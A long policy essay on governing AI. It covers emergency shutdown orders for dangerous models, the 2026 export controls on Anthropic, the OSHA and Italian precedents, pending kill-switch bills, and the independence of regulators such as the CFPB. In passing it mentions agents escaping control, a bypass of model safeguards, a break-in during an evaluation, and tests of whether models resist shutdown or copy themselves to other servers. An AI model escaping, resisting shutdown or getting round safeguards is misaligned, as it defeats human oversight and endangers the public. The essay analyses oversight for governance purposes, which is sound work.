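One objection to separating investigators from decision-makers is that AI regulators are too small to split up. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff in July. If the unit had to keep half of them separate to judge the other half's work, it would run fewer tests and probably worse ones.

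But three or four people who read the file and question both sides can judge the work of a much larger team of investigators. They can serve part-time and come from universities, other regulators or national AI authorities. The Commission's merger panels borrow officials from other cases for a short time and work within strict legal deadlines. Courts can appoint their own technical experts.

Delay is a more serious worry. In 2021 Britain's Financial Conduct Authority moved several kinds of decision from its committee to its managers so that it could act faster. These included many refusals of licences and restrictions on firms' business, but contested fines stayed with the committee. That division seems reasonable, because a company waiting for a decision on a fine is usually no danger to anyone in the meantime, whereas a firm that is losing its customers' money may be. Unlike fines, orders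 to stop a dangerous model need a quick decision first and an independent review soon afterwards.

Having one body both investigate and decide does not guarantee speed, either. The SEC brought its case against Jarkesy before its own judge in 2013 and did not issue its final order until 2020. Four years later the Supreme Court ruled that he should have had a jury.

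## Emergency orders to stop a dangerous AI model

An emergency order takes effect at once, before the company has had a full hearing. An AI regulator needs this power because an escaped agent can attack hundreds of systems before an ordinary case reaches its first deadline. But stopping a model also cuts off every hospital, bank and programmer that relies on it, and officials will usually have to decide before they know how bad the danger is. The experience of other regulators suggests that officials should be able to stop a model for a few days on their own authority, but should need a judge's approval for anything longer.

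Article 93 of the EU's AI Act is in force and lets the European Commission require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. American shutdown laws are all still proposals. American officials have nonetheless caused a developer to switch off two models by using a law that Congress wrote for other purposes.

### The export controls on Anthropic

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed his executive order on vetting advanced models. The order disclaimed any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", according to *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026). Ten days later the Commerce Department imposed the export controls that led Anthropic to switch off two new models for everyone. Users regained access on 1 July, 19 days after losing it, according to the company's dates in The News International's *What Anthropic's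 draft AI bill would let Washington block?*.

The government had a reasonable case for acting quickly. Somebody had found a way round the models' safeguards, and foreign spies or criminals might have used it for cyberattacks. No statute let an agency stop a dangerous model, but export-control law already let the department restrict foreigners' access to sensitive technology, even inside the United States.

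The case for keeping the controls was weaker. The department came to accept that the same method worked on rival models, so an attacker who lost access to Anthropic's model could have used another. The department could have restricted those models too, but it withdrew the order instead, which suggests that it no longer thought the danger justified a ban.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objects that the government imposed the controls with almost no justification. It says officials did not have to meet any threshold or publish their reasons, and nobody could appeal their decision, so a president could use the same power against a company whose chatbot he considered "too woke". It also reports that Emil Michael, vice-chair of the White House task force on AI, said the government would probably use export controls again against a company that did not "cooperate".

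Cato is right about the missing threshold and reasons, but it goes too far in claiming that a company cannot turn to the courts. Congress has exempted export-control decisions from most ordinary judicial review, but a company can still argue in court that an order violates the Constitution, as Anthropic did over the Pentagon's supply-chain label. Michael's remark is more worrying, because a company can refuse to cooperate even when its models aren't dangerous. Using export controls to punish that refusal would be overreach even if the law allowed it.

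The Institute for Law & AI concluded from the episode that Congress should deal with such risks in a "transparent, legally sound, and democratically legitimate way". A new law would give companies little protection if the government could still choose export controls whenever the law's procedure was inconvenient.

### How emergency workplace rules fared in court

Under a 1970 law, the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) can issue an emergency safety rule without first publishing a proposal and considering public comments, as it normally must. It can do this if workers face "grave danger" from a harmful substance or a new hazard, and if the emergency rule is "necessary" to protect them. OSHA is supposed to replace the emergency rule with an ordinary one within six months. If somebody sues, OSHA has to show substantial evidence for both the danger and the necessity.

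OSHA issued nine emergency rules between 1971 and 1983. Opponents challenged six of them in court. Judges blocked four, struck down part of a fifth, and left the sixth, which covered a chemical used to make plastics, fully in force.

Two of OSHA's court defeats are useful to anyone drafting an AI order. In 1973 a court rejected emergency rules for two suspected carcinogens, largely because OSHA had not properly explained its reasons. In 1983 OSHA cut the permitted level of asbestos in the air by three-quarters and estimated that six months of the new limit would eventually save about 80 lives. A court found the estimate too uncertain and said OSHA could have achieved much of the benefit by enforcing its existing rules on respirators.

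OSHA did not issue another emergency rule until 2021, during the Covid-19 pandemic. A rule for healthcare employers mostly lapsed that December without a court decision. A much broader rule, issued in November, required employers with at least 100 staff to ensure that workers either got vaccinated or wore masks and took weekly tests. It covered about 84 million people, and OSHA estimated that it would save more than 6,500 lives in six months.

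The Supreme Court blocked that rule by six votes to three in January 2022, in *NFIB v. OSHA*. The majority didn't dispute the estimate. They said Congress had told OSHA to deal with dangers at work, whereas people could catch Covid-19 anywhere. They also said an agency needs clear permission from Congress for a measure of such economic and political importance. The dissenting justices replied that workers often could not avoid crowded indoor workplaces, and that judges knew less about the danger than OSHA did.

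Courts had therefore completely blocked five of the seven emergency rules they ruled on. That rate can't be applied directly to AI shutdown orders, because companies are more likely to challenge weak rules than strong ones, and because an OSHA rule binds whole industries, while a shutdown order would usually apply to one developer and one model.

The grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX is closer in that respect. A second 737 MAX crashed on 10 March 2019, and three days later the Federal Aviation Administration grounded the model after satellite data showed similarities with the first crash. Boeing supported the order, which lasted 20 months. Critics mainly complained that the agency had acted too late, since China had grounded the planes two days earlier. A regulator can have a clear emergency power and still hesitate to use it against an important national company.

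*NFIB* matters more to how Congress writes an AI law than to how officials apply it. If a regulator tried to stop a widely used model under a general consumer-protection clause, it would invite the objection that defeated OSHA, that Congress had not clearly authorized the action. The law should say explicitly that the regulator can stop an AI model, and for what kinds of danger.

### Italy's order against ChatGPT

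On 20 March 2023, a software fault exposed some ChatGPT users' conversation titles and payment details. Ten days later, the Italian data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy. The authority's president signed the order alone, under an urgency rule that required the board to confirm it afterwards. The authority objected that OpenAI had not told people how it used their data, had no evident legal basis for training its models on personal information, and did not check users' ages. It also objected that ChatGPT gave inaccurate information about people.

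OpenAI blocked users in Italy. On 11 April the authority published a list of changes OpenAI had to make before the end of the month, including a privacy notice and a way for people to object to the use of their data. OpenAI made enough of them to restore the service on 28 April. The block might have lasted far longer without a list, because OpenAI would have had to guess what would satisfy the authority.

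David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky measured some of the effects in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) by comparing code posted on the website GitHub by more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries. Italian programmers' output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered. Use of tools for getting round internet blocks rose at the same time, and many users probably escaped the order altogether.

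Most of the authority's complaints did not require an immediate stop. OpenAI had already fixed the fault that exposed payment details, and its training methods were no more harmful in the last week of March than in the month before. No other European authority stopped the service. An ordinary investigation with a deadline would probably have produced similar changes, though more slowly.

In December 2024 the authority announced a €15 million fine over ChatGPT, and OpenAI appealed. A court in Rome suspended the fine in 2025 and annulled it in March 2026, according to press reports. The ruling did not decide whether the 2023 emergency order was lawful, because OpenAI had complied with that order without challenging it in court.

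Police searched the authority's offices in January 2026 while investigating it for suspected embezzlement and corruption. The press linked the allegations to expenses and dealings with other companies, not to ChatGPT, and the allegations don't show whether the 2023 order was justified. But an order that one person signs in a hurry depends heavily on trust in that person. A written record of the evidence gives outsiders another way to judge the order if the authority's integrity is later questioned.

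### When stopping a model is worth the cost

A regulator could multiply the probability of harm by its size, and order the model stopped if the result exceeds the loss that stopping it would cause.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that stopping a model costs its developer and users $100 million a day, and that officials fear a cyberattack that would do $1 billion of damage. If there is a 5% chance of the attack that day, a stop prevents $50 million of damage on average, which is less than it costs. If the chance is 20%, a stop prevents $200 million, which is more than it costs. The break-even point is a 10% chance, or 0.1% for an attack that would do $100 billion of damage.

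| Size of the harm | Probability needed for a one-day stop | Probability needed for a seven-day stop |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 10% | 70% |
| $10 billion | 1% | 7% |
| $100 billion | 0.1% | 0.7% |

The probability here is the chance that the harm would occur during the stop and that the stop would prevent it.

No single standard of proof works for all these cases. If the law required officials to show that a disaster was more likely than not, they would have to accept a 5% chance of losing $100 billion, an average loss of $5 billion, to save $100 million. If the law accepted any credible evidence of a serious danger, they could spend $100 million to remove a 1% chance of losing $1 billion, an average loss of only $10 million. Legislators should therefore require a lower probability when the possible harm is greater.

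The same arithmetic supports trying milder measures first. Suppose switching off only the model's ability to run computer code costs $5 million a day and removes 80% of the risk of the $1 billion attack. That measure is worthwhile if the chance of the attack is above about 0.6%. A full stop would cost another $95 million a day and remove the remaining 20% of the risk, so the extra step is worthwhile only if the chance is above 47.5%.

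Officials should weigh the costs and benefits again each time they consider renewing the order. Suppose stopping the model costs $100 million a day. If the chance of a $1 billion attack that day is 20% on Monday, a stop prevents $200 million of damage on average, so officials should order it. If engineers have blocked the attacker's route by Thursday and the chance has fallen to 2%, another day's stop prevents only $20 million of damage on average, so officials should let the model run again. If nobody is using the time to fix the fault, the stop may only postpone the attack.

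The calculation is much less reliable when nobody knows the probabilities, as will normally be the case with AI. No AI agent has yet caused $100 billion of damage, so there is no record from which to estimate the chance of it. One honest expert might put the chance at 1% and another at 0.001%. The expected damage is ten times the cost of a one-day stop on the first estimate and a hundredth of that cost on the second. An official who wants to stop a model can also keep imagining larger harms until the calculation justifies a stop.

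The harm a stop would prevent is also hard to estimate, since attackers may have rival models to turn to, as they did in June. If nine in ten would switch, the stop prevents only a tenth of the harm, and the break-even probability for a $100 billion attack rises from 0.1% to 1%.

Officials may be right to stop a model whenever there is a 1% chance of a $100 billion disaster, but even if their estimates are perfect, about 99 of every 100 stops will turn out to have been unnecessary. Each of those could cause a scandal over regulatory overreach. Officials should therefore record their estimates and evidence when they issue an order, so that a later inquiry can judge what they knew at the time.

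### What the law and the proposals allow

The most detailed American proposal is the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill that Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced on 23 July. It would require large AI companies to keep the technical ability to shut down their models, and would let the secretary of homeland security order them to use it. It would apply to systems whose training would cost more than $100 million in computing power, and to companies that earn at least $500 million a year from them. A company that defied an emergency order could be fined up to $20 million a day.

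California's report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, came out in mid-November. The state's Government Operations Agency prepared it with advice from the governor's expert panel. The state cannot order a shutdown on these terms until the legislature passes a law (UA.News, *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*).

These two proposals, Anthropic's draft bill and Article 93 differ in these ways:

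| | California's report | AI Kill Switch Act | Anthropic's draft | Article 93 of the EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Recommendation | Bill | Company proposal | In force |
| Trigger | Imminent catastrophe or serious risk of losing control | An incident that has already happened, including a loss of control | Imminent risk of over 50 deaths or severe injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from listed causes | A breach of some duties, or serious concern about a systemic risk |
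| Who decides | State officials | Secretary of homeland security | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | European Commission |
| Limit on the measure | The least restrictive that removes the threat | Proportionate to the incident | Suspension only through the court | Necessary and appropriate |
| Court review | Afterwards, though a judge can suspend the order | Afterwards, in the federal appeals court in Washington | Beforehand | Afterwards, though the EU's courts can suspend the measure |

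Two other federal bills are still being developed. The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act published an outline on 19 November and were still seeking expert advice on the text. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs describes the bill's shutdown power as "targeted emergency authority" over models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". On the same day, Representative Lori Trahan released a section-by-section summary of her revised FRONTIER Act, which would let the government issue corrective orders to halt the deployment of dangerous models. She had not released the full text by the end of the month, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

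None of the federal bills is likely to pass soon. Any that have not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Lau and colleagues count 56 Democrats in the next Senate, four short of the number usually needed to end debate on a bill, and the president could veto any bill that passes. The delay at least gives the sponsors time to correct the drafting.

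### The trigger and the evidence

The text of the Kill Switch Act covers much more than systems that can cause catastrophic harm, although the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) presents the bill as a power over such systems. One of the bill's triggers is a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a model pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. A shop's customer-service agent that started granting refunds against instructions could meet this definition without risking catastrophic harm.

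In other ways the trigger is too narrow. It covers only incidents that have already happened, so the secretary would have to wait even if testers had shown that a model was about to help somebody build a biological weapon. It also excludes conduct during structured testing. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* notes that the break-in at Hugging Face, which prompted the bill, happened during an evaluation and might not have counted. The bill should cover any model that reaches real systems outside its test.

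Anthropic's draft would allow intervention before harm occurred. The danger would have to come from a cyberattack, a biological weapon or a model that escapes its developer's control, and Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill* reports that it must also be foreseeable and imminent. Independent evaluators who found such a danger would have to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours. The draft's trigger for intervention is clearer than the Kill Switch Act's, but Anthropic wrote it and would benefit from a high threshold. The minimum levels of harm it sets seem reasonable for a full shutdown but are too high for a milder measure, such as blocking the few accounts that are using a model for an attack.

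In California, state officials would step in only if the developer could not or would not contain the danger, according to Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*. Giving the developer the first chance to act makes sense, because it knows the system best and can usually stop it fastest. But a company might claim for days that it had nearly solved the problem, so the law should let officials set a deadline, in hours if necessary, after which they may act regardless of the progress the company reports.

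California's legislators will also have to define how much evidence officials need to order a stop. "Credible" evidence might mean one engineer's detailed warning, while "compelling" evidence might require test results that other experts have confirmed. A sensible law would let officials order a brief or partial stop on credible evidence but require compelling evidence for a long one.

Article 93 has a different kind of gap. The Commission can require a provider to reduce a systemic risk if an evaluation of the model has raised serious and substantiated concern. The clause on withdrawing a model does not repeat that condition, but a provider would argue in court that withdrawal, as the harsher measure, cannot need less evidence. The Commission would be safer if it evaluated the model first, but that takes time. It could avoid the problem by publishing guidelines on the evidence it would need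 for an urgent withdrawal.

### Who signs, and what they can order

A cabinet secretary can decide within hours but serves a president who may have friends and enemies among the AI companies. Under the Kill Switch Act, the secretary of homeland security would have to consult the secretary of commerce and the director of national intelligence. Consulting them might improve the information behind an order but would not make the decision more independent, because all three officials serve the same president.

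A proposed ballot initiative in California offers another design. The Legislative Analyst's Office's *A.G. File No. 2025-034* (2026) describes a seven-member commission, with members qualified in fields such as AI safety and corporate governance, that could issue emergency orders against imminent catastrophic harm. Seven people are harder to pressure than one, but also harder to assemble at short notice. To avoid delay, the commission could let one member sign an order lasting a day, until the others met.

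Anthropic would leave the decision to a judge and forbid every other federal department, agency or officer to halt a model. That would prevent a repeat of June, when a department found a way to stop models without any shutdown law. A federal judge can also act quickly, issuing a temporary restraining order without hearing the other side if waiting would cause immediate and irreparable harm. Such an order normally lasts at most 14 days. But an official may still need some hours to explain an unfamiliar kind of attack to a judge, and should be able to stop the model in the meantime.

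Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited regulation, doubts that the government could use such a power well. He told Reason (*'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, 2026) that officials were "very unlikely" to be able to stop a cyberattack immediately under a law like this, and were far more likely to misuse it. He also expects companies to do the minimum the rules require instead of competing on safety.

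Thierer is probably right that officials will often be slower than the developer, so companies' own ability to shut down their models may matter more than the government's power to order a shutdown. Under California's plan, developers would have to work out with cloud providers how to stop training, disable agents and cut off access. Independent experts would regularly test whether a model could resist the shutdown or copy parts of itself to other servers. These tests would also reduce the second problem Thierer raises, since a company could not satisfy them with paperwork. The California report concedes that the tests and a government order would both do little about a model already running on servers beyond the developer's control.

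The Kill Switch Act lists useful steps short of a full shutdown. A company could slow the model down, limit access, disable one capability or return customers to an earlier version. The bill requires the secretary to consider these steps only when writing the rules on companies' ability to shut models down. An emergency order must be proportionate to the "nature and immediacy" of the incident, which leaves out how the order would affect hospitals and other users. The bill mentions the risk to critical infrastructure only in the part on general rules. It should require the secretary to consider that risk before every order.

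Officials also need to ask the company how it would carry out an order. The export controls looked limited because they applied only to foreign nationals, but they ended up shutting out everyone. A short call might have revealed that Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign nationals.

### Reasons and review

The Kill Switch Act requires a report to Congress after every order, but it sets no deadline for the report and does not require the secretary to give the company written reasons. The EU's rules are better here. They require reasons, and if the Commission urgently acts before hearing the provider, it must hear the provider as soon as possible afterwards and promptly review its decision.

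An AI regulator that issues an emergency order should state in writing what the danger is, what the evidence is, and why a milder measure would not be enough. It should also list what the company has to do to get the order lifted, as the Italian authority did in its April list. If some evidence is secret, the regulator can give it to the judge separately and publish a shorter version of its reasons. Two pages are enough for all this, and an official who cannot write them probably lacks the evidence for a shutdown.

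Review under the Kill Switch Act could be slow. A company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, and the secretary would have five days to reply. If the secretary did not reply in that time, the request would fail. At the invented figure of $100 million a day, the stop could cost $700 million by that deadline. The company could also ask the appeals court in Washington to review the order, but the bill would not require the court to act quickly.

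California would let the company ask a judge for a temporary injunction while the order stayed in force. This protects the public better than suspending every order on appeal, because a company with a dangerous model would always appeal. But the company would have to start the case and persuade the judge. Officials who stop a business without a hearing should have to go to the judge themselves and justify the order.

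One workable rule would let officials stop a model for up to 72 hours and make them ask a judge within that time for any extension. The judge could extend the order for up to 14 days at a time. Officials would need only credible evidence of a large and imminent harm to issue the first order. To get each extension, they would have to show what they had learned since the previous order, what remained dangerous, and why a partial restriction would not work.

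### Expiry and the inquiry afterwards

The Kill Switch Act sets no expiry date and no duty to lift an order when the danger has passed. The secretary could leave a model switched off indefinitely unless a court intervened. California's report recommends that officials rescind an order once the imminent danger is over. That is better, but the officials who issued the order would also decide when the danger had ended. They would be blamed if they restored a model and it caused a disaster, but would lose nothing themselves if it stayed off for another month. An automatic expiry date corrects this incentive, because officials would have to make and defend a new decision to keep the model off.

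The drawback of an expiry date is that the order might lapse before engineers finish studying a complicated fault, and a company could stall by handing over data slowly. The judge should be able to grant a longer extension if the company caused the delay. If a danger is permanent, the regulator should bring an ordinary case and seek an ordinary restriction. OSHA's law similarly provides for a permanent rule to replace the emergency one.

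After each shutdown in California, the Office of Emergency Services would investigate and update its safety guidance. The office knows the subject, but it may have helped issue the order and would then be reluctant to report that the order was a mistake. An inspector from outside the regulator should lead the part of the inquiry that examines the officials' decisions.

That inquiry should also look at cases in which officials considered an order and did not issue one. If it examines only the orders that were issued, officials will learn that they can avoid criticism by doing nothing, and they may wait for a second accident before they act.

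## Who leads, funds and watches the regulator

Outsiders can correct an enforcement body by dismissing its head, cutting its funding or examining its files. They can use the same powers to protect a friend. A minister who can sack the head of the heater regulator can stop her from hounding Calder over a mislabelled box, but he can also stop her from investigating a Calder factory in his constituency.

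The United States has twice made an enforcement body unusually independent after a scandal. Congress abandoned the first, the independent counsel, largely because nobody could restrain the prosecutors. The second, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), still exists but stopped most of its work once a hostile president controlled it. In June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that presidents can dismiss the heads of most federal agencies at will. A US AI regulator will therefore need other protections, and the CFPB's experience suggests that specific duties written into the law are among the most useful.

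### The independent counsel law

In October 1973 President Nixon ordered his attorney general to dismiss Archibald Cox, the special prosecutor investigating him over Watergate. The attorney general and his deputy resigned rather than obey, and the next official in line dismissed Cox. In 1978 Congress passed a law to make such prosecutors independent of the president.

The law applied when the attorney general received specific and credible information that the president, a cabinet member or another senior official might have committed a federal crime. The attorney general then had 90 days to look into it, without subpoenas or a grand jury. The attorney general then had to ask a panel of three judges to appoint an independent counsel, unless the inquiry had found no reasonable grounds to go further. The judges chose the counsel and defined what the counsel would investigate. Only the attorney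 general could dismiss the counsel, and only for good cause.

This was a low threshold, and an attorney general without subpoena power could seldom rule out an allegation. The first case, in 1979, concerned a claim that President Carter's chief of staff had used cocaine at a New York nightclub. The prosecutor found too little evidence to charge him.

An independent counsel had no fixed budget or deadline. An ordinary prosecutor eventually drops a weak case because other cases need the staff. An independent counsel had only one target, and one who dropped the case would have to explain to the public why the money had produced no charges. The clearest example is David Barrett's investigation of Henry Cisneros, a member of President Clinton's cabinet who had lied to the FBI about payments to a former mistress. Cisneros pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour in 1999 and paid a $10,000 fine, but Barrett's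 office stayed open until 2006 and cost more than $20 million.

The Supreme Court upheld the law in *Morrison v. Olson* (1988) by seven votes to one. The majority reasoned that the attorney general's power to dismiss a counsel for good cause left the president enough control. Justice Antonin Scalia, the lone dissenter, argued that prosecution is an executive power and that the Constitution gives all such power to the president. He also predicted that a prosecutor appointed to investigate one person would keep looking until he found something, and warned that judges might pick somebody hostile to the administration. Alexia Morrison, the counsel in that case, decided not to charge her target, Theodore Olson. Most of the roughly twenty independent counsels charged nobody, so Scalia's prediction was generally wrong, though it was much closer to the truth in the largest investigations.

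### Why both parties let the law lapse

Lawrence Walsh became independent counsel in December 1986 to investigate the Iran-Contra affair. Officials under President Reagan had secretly sold weapons to Iran and used some of the proceeds to fund rebels in Nicaragua, despite a congressional ban on such aid. Walsh charged 14 people and won 11 convictions, but appeals courts overturned two of them. His investigation took about seven years and cost around $47 million.

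Four days before the 1992 election, Walsh's office filed a new charge against the former defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger. It included a note suggesting that President Bush had known more about the arms sales than he had admitted. Bush lost the election, a judge dismissed the charge because Walsh had filed it too late, and Bush pardoned Weinberger and five others on Christmas Eve. Republicans were furious, and the independent counsel law lapsed that December.

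Democrats revived the independent counsel law in 1994, and within weeks a panel of judges used it to appoint Kenneth Starr, a former official in the Bush administration. Starr replaced Robert Fiske, whom the attorney general had already appointed to investigate Whitewater, a failed property deal involving the Clintons. The panel's presiding judge had recently had lunch with two Republican senators, one of whom was a prominent critic of Fiske. Nobody proved that they had discussed the appointment, but Democrats distrusted Starr from the start.

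Starr won convictions against the governor of Arkansas and several of the Clintons' former business partners. He also obtained permission to investigate other matters, including whether Clinton had lied under oath about his affair with Monica Lewinsky. The House impeached Clinton over this in December 1998, and the Senate acquitted him. Starr's successor closed the Whitewater inquiry in 2002, saying there was not enough evidence to charge either of the Clintons. The investigation lasted nearly eight years and cost about $70 million.

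By 1999 each party had seen an independent counsel damage its own president. Starr himself told the Senate that it should not renew the independent counsel law. The law had a five-year sunset clause, so Congress could end it by doing nothing, and it expired on 30 June 1999.

The Justice Department replaced the independent counsel law with its own rules. The attorney general now appoints a special counsel from outside the government, defines the subject of the investigation, approves the budget, and decides each year whether the work should continue. The attorney general can also veto a step that departs too far from the department's normal practice, but must eventually report the veto to Congress. Dismissing the special counsel still requires a good reason, although a later attorney general could repeal the rules.

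These rules fixed the problems of high spending and drift into new subjects, but gave up much of the investigators' independence. Robert Mueller's investigation of Russian interference in the 2016 election took 22 months and cost about $32 million. But his report went to the attorney general, William Barr, who published his own summary weeks before the report itself. Mueller complained that the summary had not fully captured the report's substance.

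AI regulators usually supervise several companies, so they have competing uses for their staff. A special unit set up to investigate one company after one incident would have no other work for its staff, so it should get a fixed budget and a date on which someone outside the unit decides whether it continues.

### The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau

Congress created the CFPB in 2010, after the financial crisis, to protect people who borrow, save or make payments. Previous regulators had neglected this work, partly because banks and their allies in Congress influenced them. Congress therefore gave the bureau a single director with a five-year term, whom the president could dismiss only for inefficiency, neglect or malfeasance. It also funded the bureau through the Federal Reserve instead of through annual votes in Congress. The director could request whatever amount was reasonably necessary,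 up to 12% of the Federal Reserve's 2009 operating expenses, adjusted for inflation.

Opponents attacked this design at once. In 2011, 44 Republican senators promised to block any nominee for director until Congress replaced the post with a commission and took control of the budget. In 2015 the director, Richard Cordray, gave critics a good example of overreach when he raised the amount that a mortgage company, PHH, had to pay from about $6 million to $109 million. An appeals court overturned his decision because the bureau had applied a new reading of the law to conduct that earlier government guidance had allowed, but it left the bureau's structure unchanged.

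In *Seila Law v. CFPB* (2020), the Supreme Court ruled by five votes to four that the director's protection from dismissal was unconstitutional, but let the bureau continue without it. President Biden was the first to benefit from the ruling, replacing Trump's appointee on his first day in office. Trump dismissed Biden's appointee in 2025. The court upheld the bureau's funding in 2024, rejecting by seven votes to two a payday lenders' group's argument that Congress had to vote on the money regularly.

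In July 2025 Congress cut the cap on the bureau's funding from 12% to 6.5%, or from about $820 million a year to about $450 million. Senate Republicans had wanted to cut it to zero, but the Senate's parliamentarian ruled that the special budget procedure they were using didn't allow that. The procedure can be used for permanent funding like the bureau's and needs only a simple majority, while an annual spending bill normally needs 60 votes. Permanent funding therefore protected the bureau from yearly cuts but made one large cut easier.

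The acting director, Russell Vought, then tried to cut off the bureau's funding by not requesting it. Government lawyers had advised that the bureau could draw only on the Federal Reserve's profits, and the Federal Reserve was making losses. According to Mondaq's *Third District Court Rejects OLC’s Interpretation Of CFPB Funding Statute*, three district judges have rejected this reading, the third in September 2026, and Vought requested funds under protest after court orders. Congress had designed the funding to protect the bureau from Congress itself, but had apparently not considered that a director might refuse to request it.

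The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, described the result on 1 December 2026 in *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau*. Popular Information's *Why the financial industry is running roughshod over American consumers* quotes the report's main figures. Between January 2025 and July 2026 the bureau's staff fell from 1,748 to 1,069. The bureau closed 83% of its examinations of companies and dropped 57% of its enforcement cases. It had usually started about 29 cases a year, but from April 2025 to October 2026 it started one, which ended in a $1 fine. It also released Navy Federal, a credit union for military families, from an order to refund $80.2 million in overdraft fees.

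The bureau's new leaders say they are correcting overreach. National Law Review's *CFPB's Latest Semiannual Report Highlights a Dramatic Shift* reports that they now prefer voluntary settlements and want to avoid new legal theories. Their main example is Bilt, a payments company that gave over $250,000 in total to more than 2,000 customers without a formal case. The PHH decision shows that the worry about new theories had some basis. But that worry cannot explain the Navy Federal decision, because charging overdraft fees to people who had enough money is a familiar kind of harm. Most of the changes were general restrictions, since they stopped cases unrelated to the alleged abuses.

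### Whether independence protected the bureau

The bureau's independence protected it from Congress for about 14 years, during which House Republicans repeatedly tried and failed to take control of its budget. But independence also gave its opponents two constitutional arguments they could not have made against an ordinary agency, and it made control of the bureau more valuable, because one appointment was enough to change the whole agency. A commission with staggered terms would have changed more slowly, at least while the law protected its members from removal.

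Opponents disliked the bureau's work as well as its structure, and they would probably have attacked it even if it had been structured differently, so it is hard to say how much of the damage came from the structure.

The CFPB's employees' union did more to preserve the agency than its structure did. The administration tried to dismiss nearly two-thirds of the remaining staff, and the union sued, arguing that officials could not close an agency that Congress had created and given work to do. An appeals court kept an injunction against the dismissals in place (Berry, June 2026, *Appeals court sides with CFPB's union, blocks job cuts*). The two sides then agreed to suspend the job cuts until the Senate confirms a permanent director (Berry, 2026, *CFPB job cuts frozen until a new director is confirmed*). A Senate committee approved Trump's nominee, Brian Johnson, on a party-line vote in September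 (Williams, 2026, *CFPB director-designate Brian Johnson clears Senate Banking*), and his confirmation by the full Senate would end the suspension.

The suit worked because the law requires the bureau to do certain things, such as collect and answer complaints. Judges can enforce a specific duty like that more easily than a general expectation that the agency will be active, but they can't make officials bring good cases. The union saved jobs at the bureau, but the bureau still started almost no enforcement actions.

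Others have taken over some of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's work. *The CFPB Has Retreated* (2026), by Ballard Spahr, a law firm that represents financial companies, describes private lawyers training to bring the cases the bureau abandoned. Democratic senators have promised to restore the bureau, according to UA.News' *US senators vow to restore consumer protection*. From January they can hold hearings and block nominees, but until 2029 the president will still choose who runs the bureau.

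### Trump v. Slaughter

In March 2025 President Trump dismissed the two Democratic members of the Federal Trade Commission. The law let him do so only for inefficiency, neglect or malfeasance, and he cited none of these. One of them, Rebecca Slaughter, sued. She relied on *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 decision in which the Supreme Court had upheld the same limit on removals.

On 29 June 2026 the court ruled against her by six votes to three. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that "Subordinates who exercise the President's power are subject to removal by him", because only then do they answer to the president, and through the president to voters. This reasoning resembles Scalia's in 1988. Texas Public Radio's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) reports that Justice Sonia Sotomayor called the decision "grievously wrong" in her dissent. The decision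 clearly exempts only agencies that exercise "no part of the executive power", a phrase quoted in National Law Review's *Supreme Court Slaughters Humprey’s Executor* (2026). A body that investigates AI companies and seeks penalties would not qualify for that exemption.

The same day, the court let Lisa Cook, a governor of the Federal Reserve, keep her post while her case continues. According to the ABA Journal, Roberts wrote that Congress had designed the Federal Reserve to be independent and that only Congress could change this. Designing an AI regulator in the hope of a similar exception would be unwise, because Cook won by one vote and a new agency would lack the central bank's long history.

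Congress can still create a commission with members from both parties, but it can't stop a president from removing them. In mid-November the Federal Trade Commission had two members, both Republicans, and three empty seats, according to Greenberg Traurig's *FTC Leadership Changes Continue* (2026). The Securities and Exchange Commission also had only two of its five seats filled, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission had one member.

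Requiring a commission to have a minimum number of members before it can act would make things worse. The National Labor Relations Board could not decide cases for most of 2025 because Trump had dismissed a member, Gwynne Wilcox, leaving it with too few. The Supreme Court later declined to review her dismissal, according to The New Republic's *Supreme Court Gives Trump More Power Over Independent Agencies*.

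The Senate may still have some influence through confirmations. On 12 November, nine days after the Democrats won control of the Senate, Trump nominated one Democrat to the SEC and one to the CFTC. Legal 500's *Trump's New Bipartisan SEC And CFTC Nominees* (2026) notes that they were his first Democratic nominees to either commission in his second term. The timing suggests a bargain but does not prove one, and he could dismiss both later.

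### How long independent agencies survive

*The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management* (Lewis, 2004) followed 423 US agencies created between 1946 and 1997. By the end of 1997 the government had abolished or substantially reorganised 250 of them, or 59%. Lewis then estimated how an agency's design affected its chance of lasting 50 years, holding its other features constant.

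| Feature | Chance of surviving 50 years with the feature | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Exempt from normal White House budget review | about 60% | 20% |
| Does regulatory work | about 48% | 25% |
| Leaders have fixed terms | about 35% | 25% |

Agencies required to have members from more than one party were more than twice as likely to last 50 years as agencies without that requirement. Agencies that Congress created by law were 20 to 30 percentage points more likely to survive than those that the president or a department created. A change of party in the White House since an agency's creation raised its yearly risk of termination by about 65%.

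Commissions without any of these protections were about a third as likely to last 50 years as otherwise similar agencies with a single head. This matters more after *Slaughter*, because new federal commissions can no longer have the protection from dismissal that used to distinguish commissions from other agencies.

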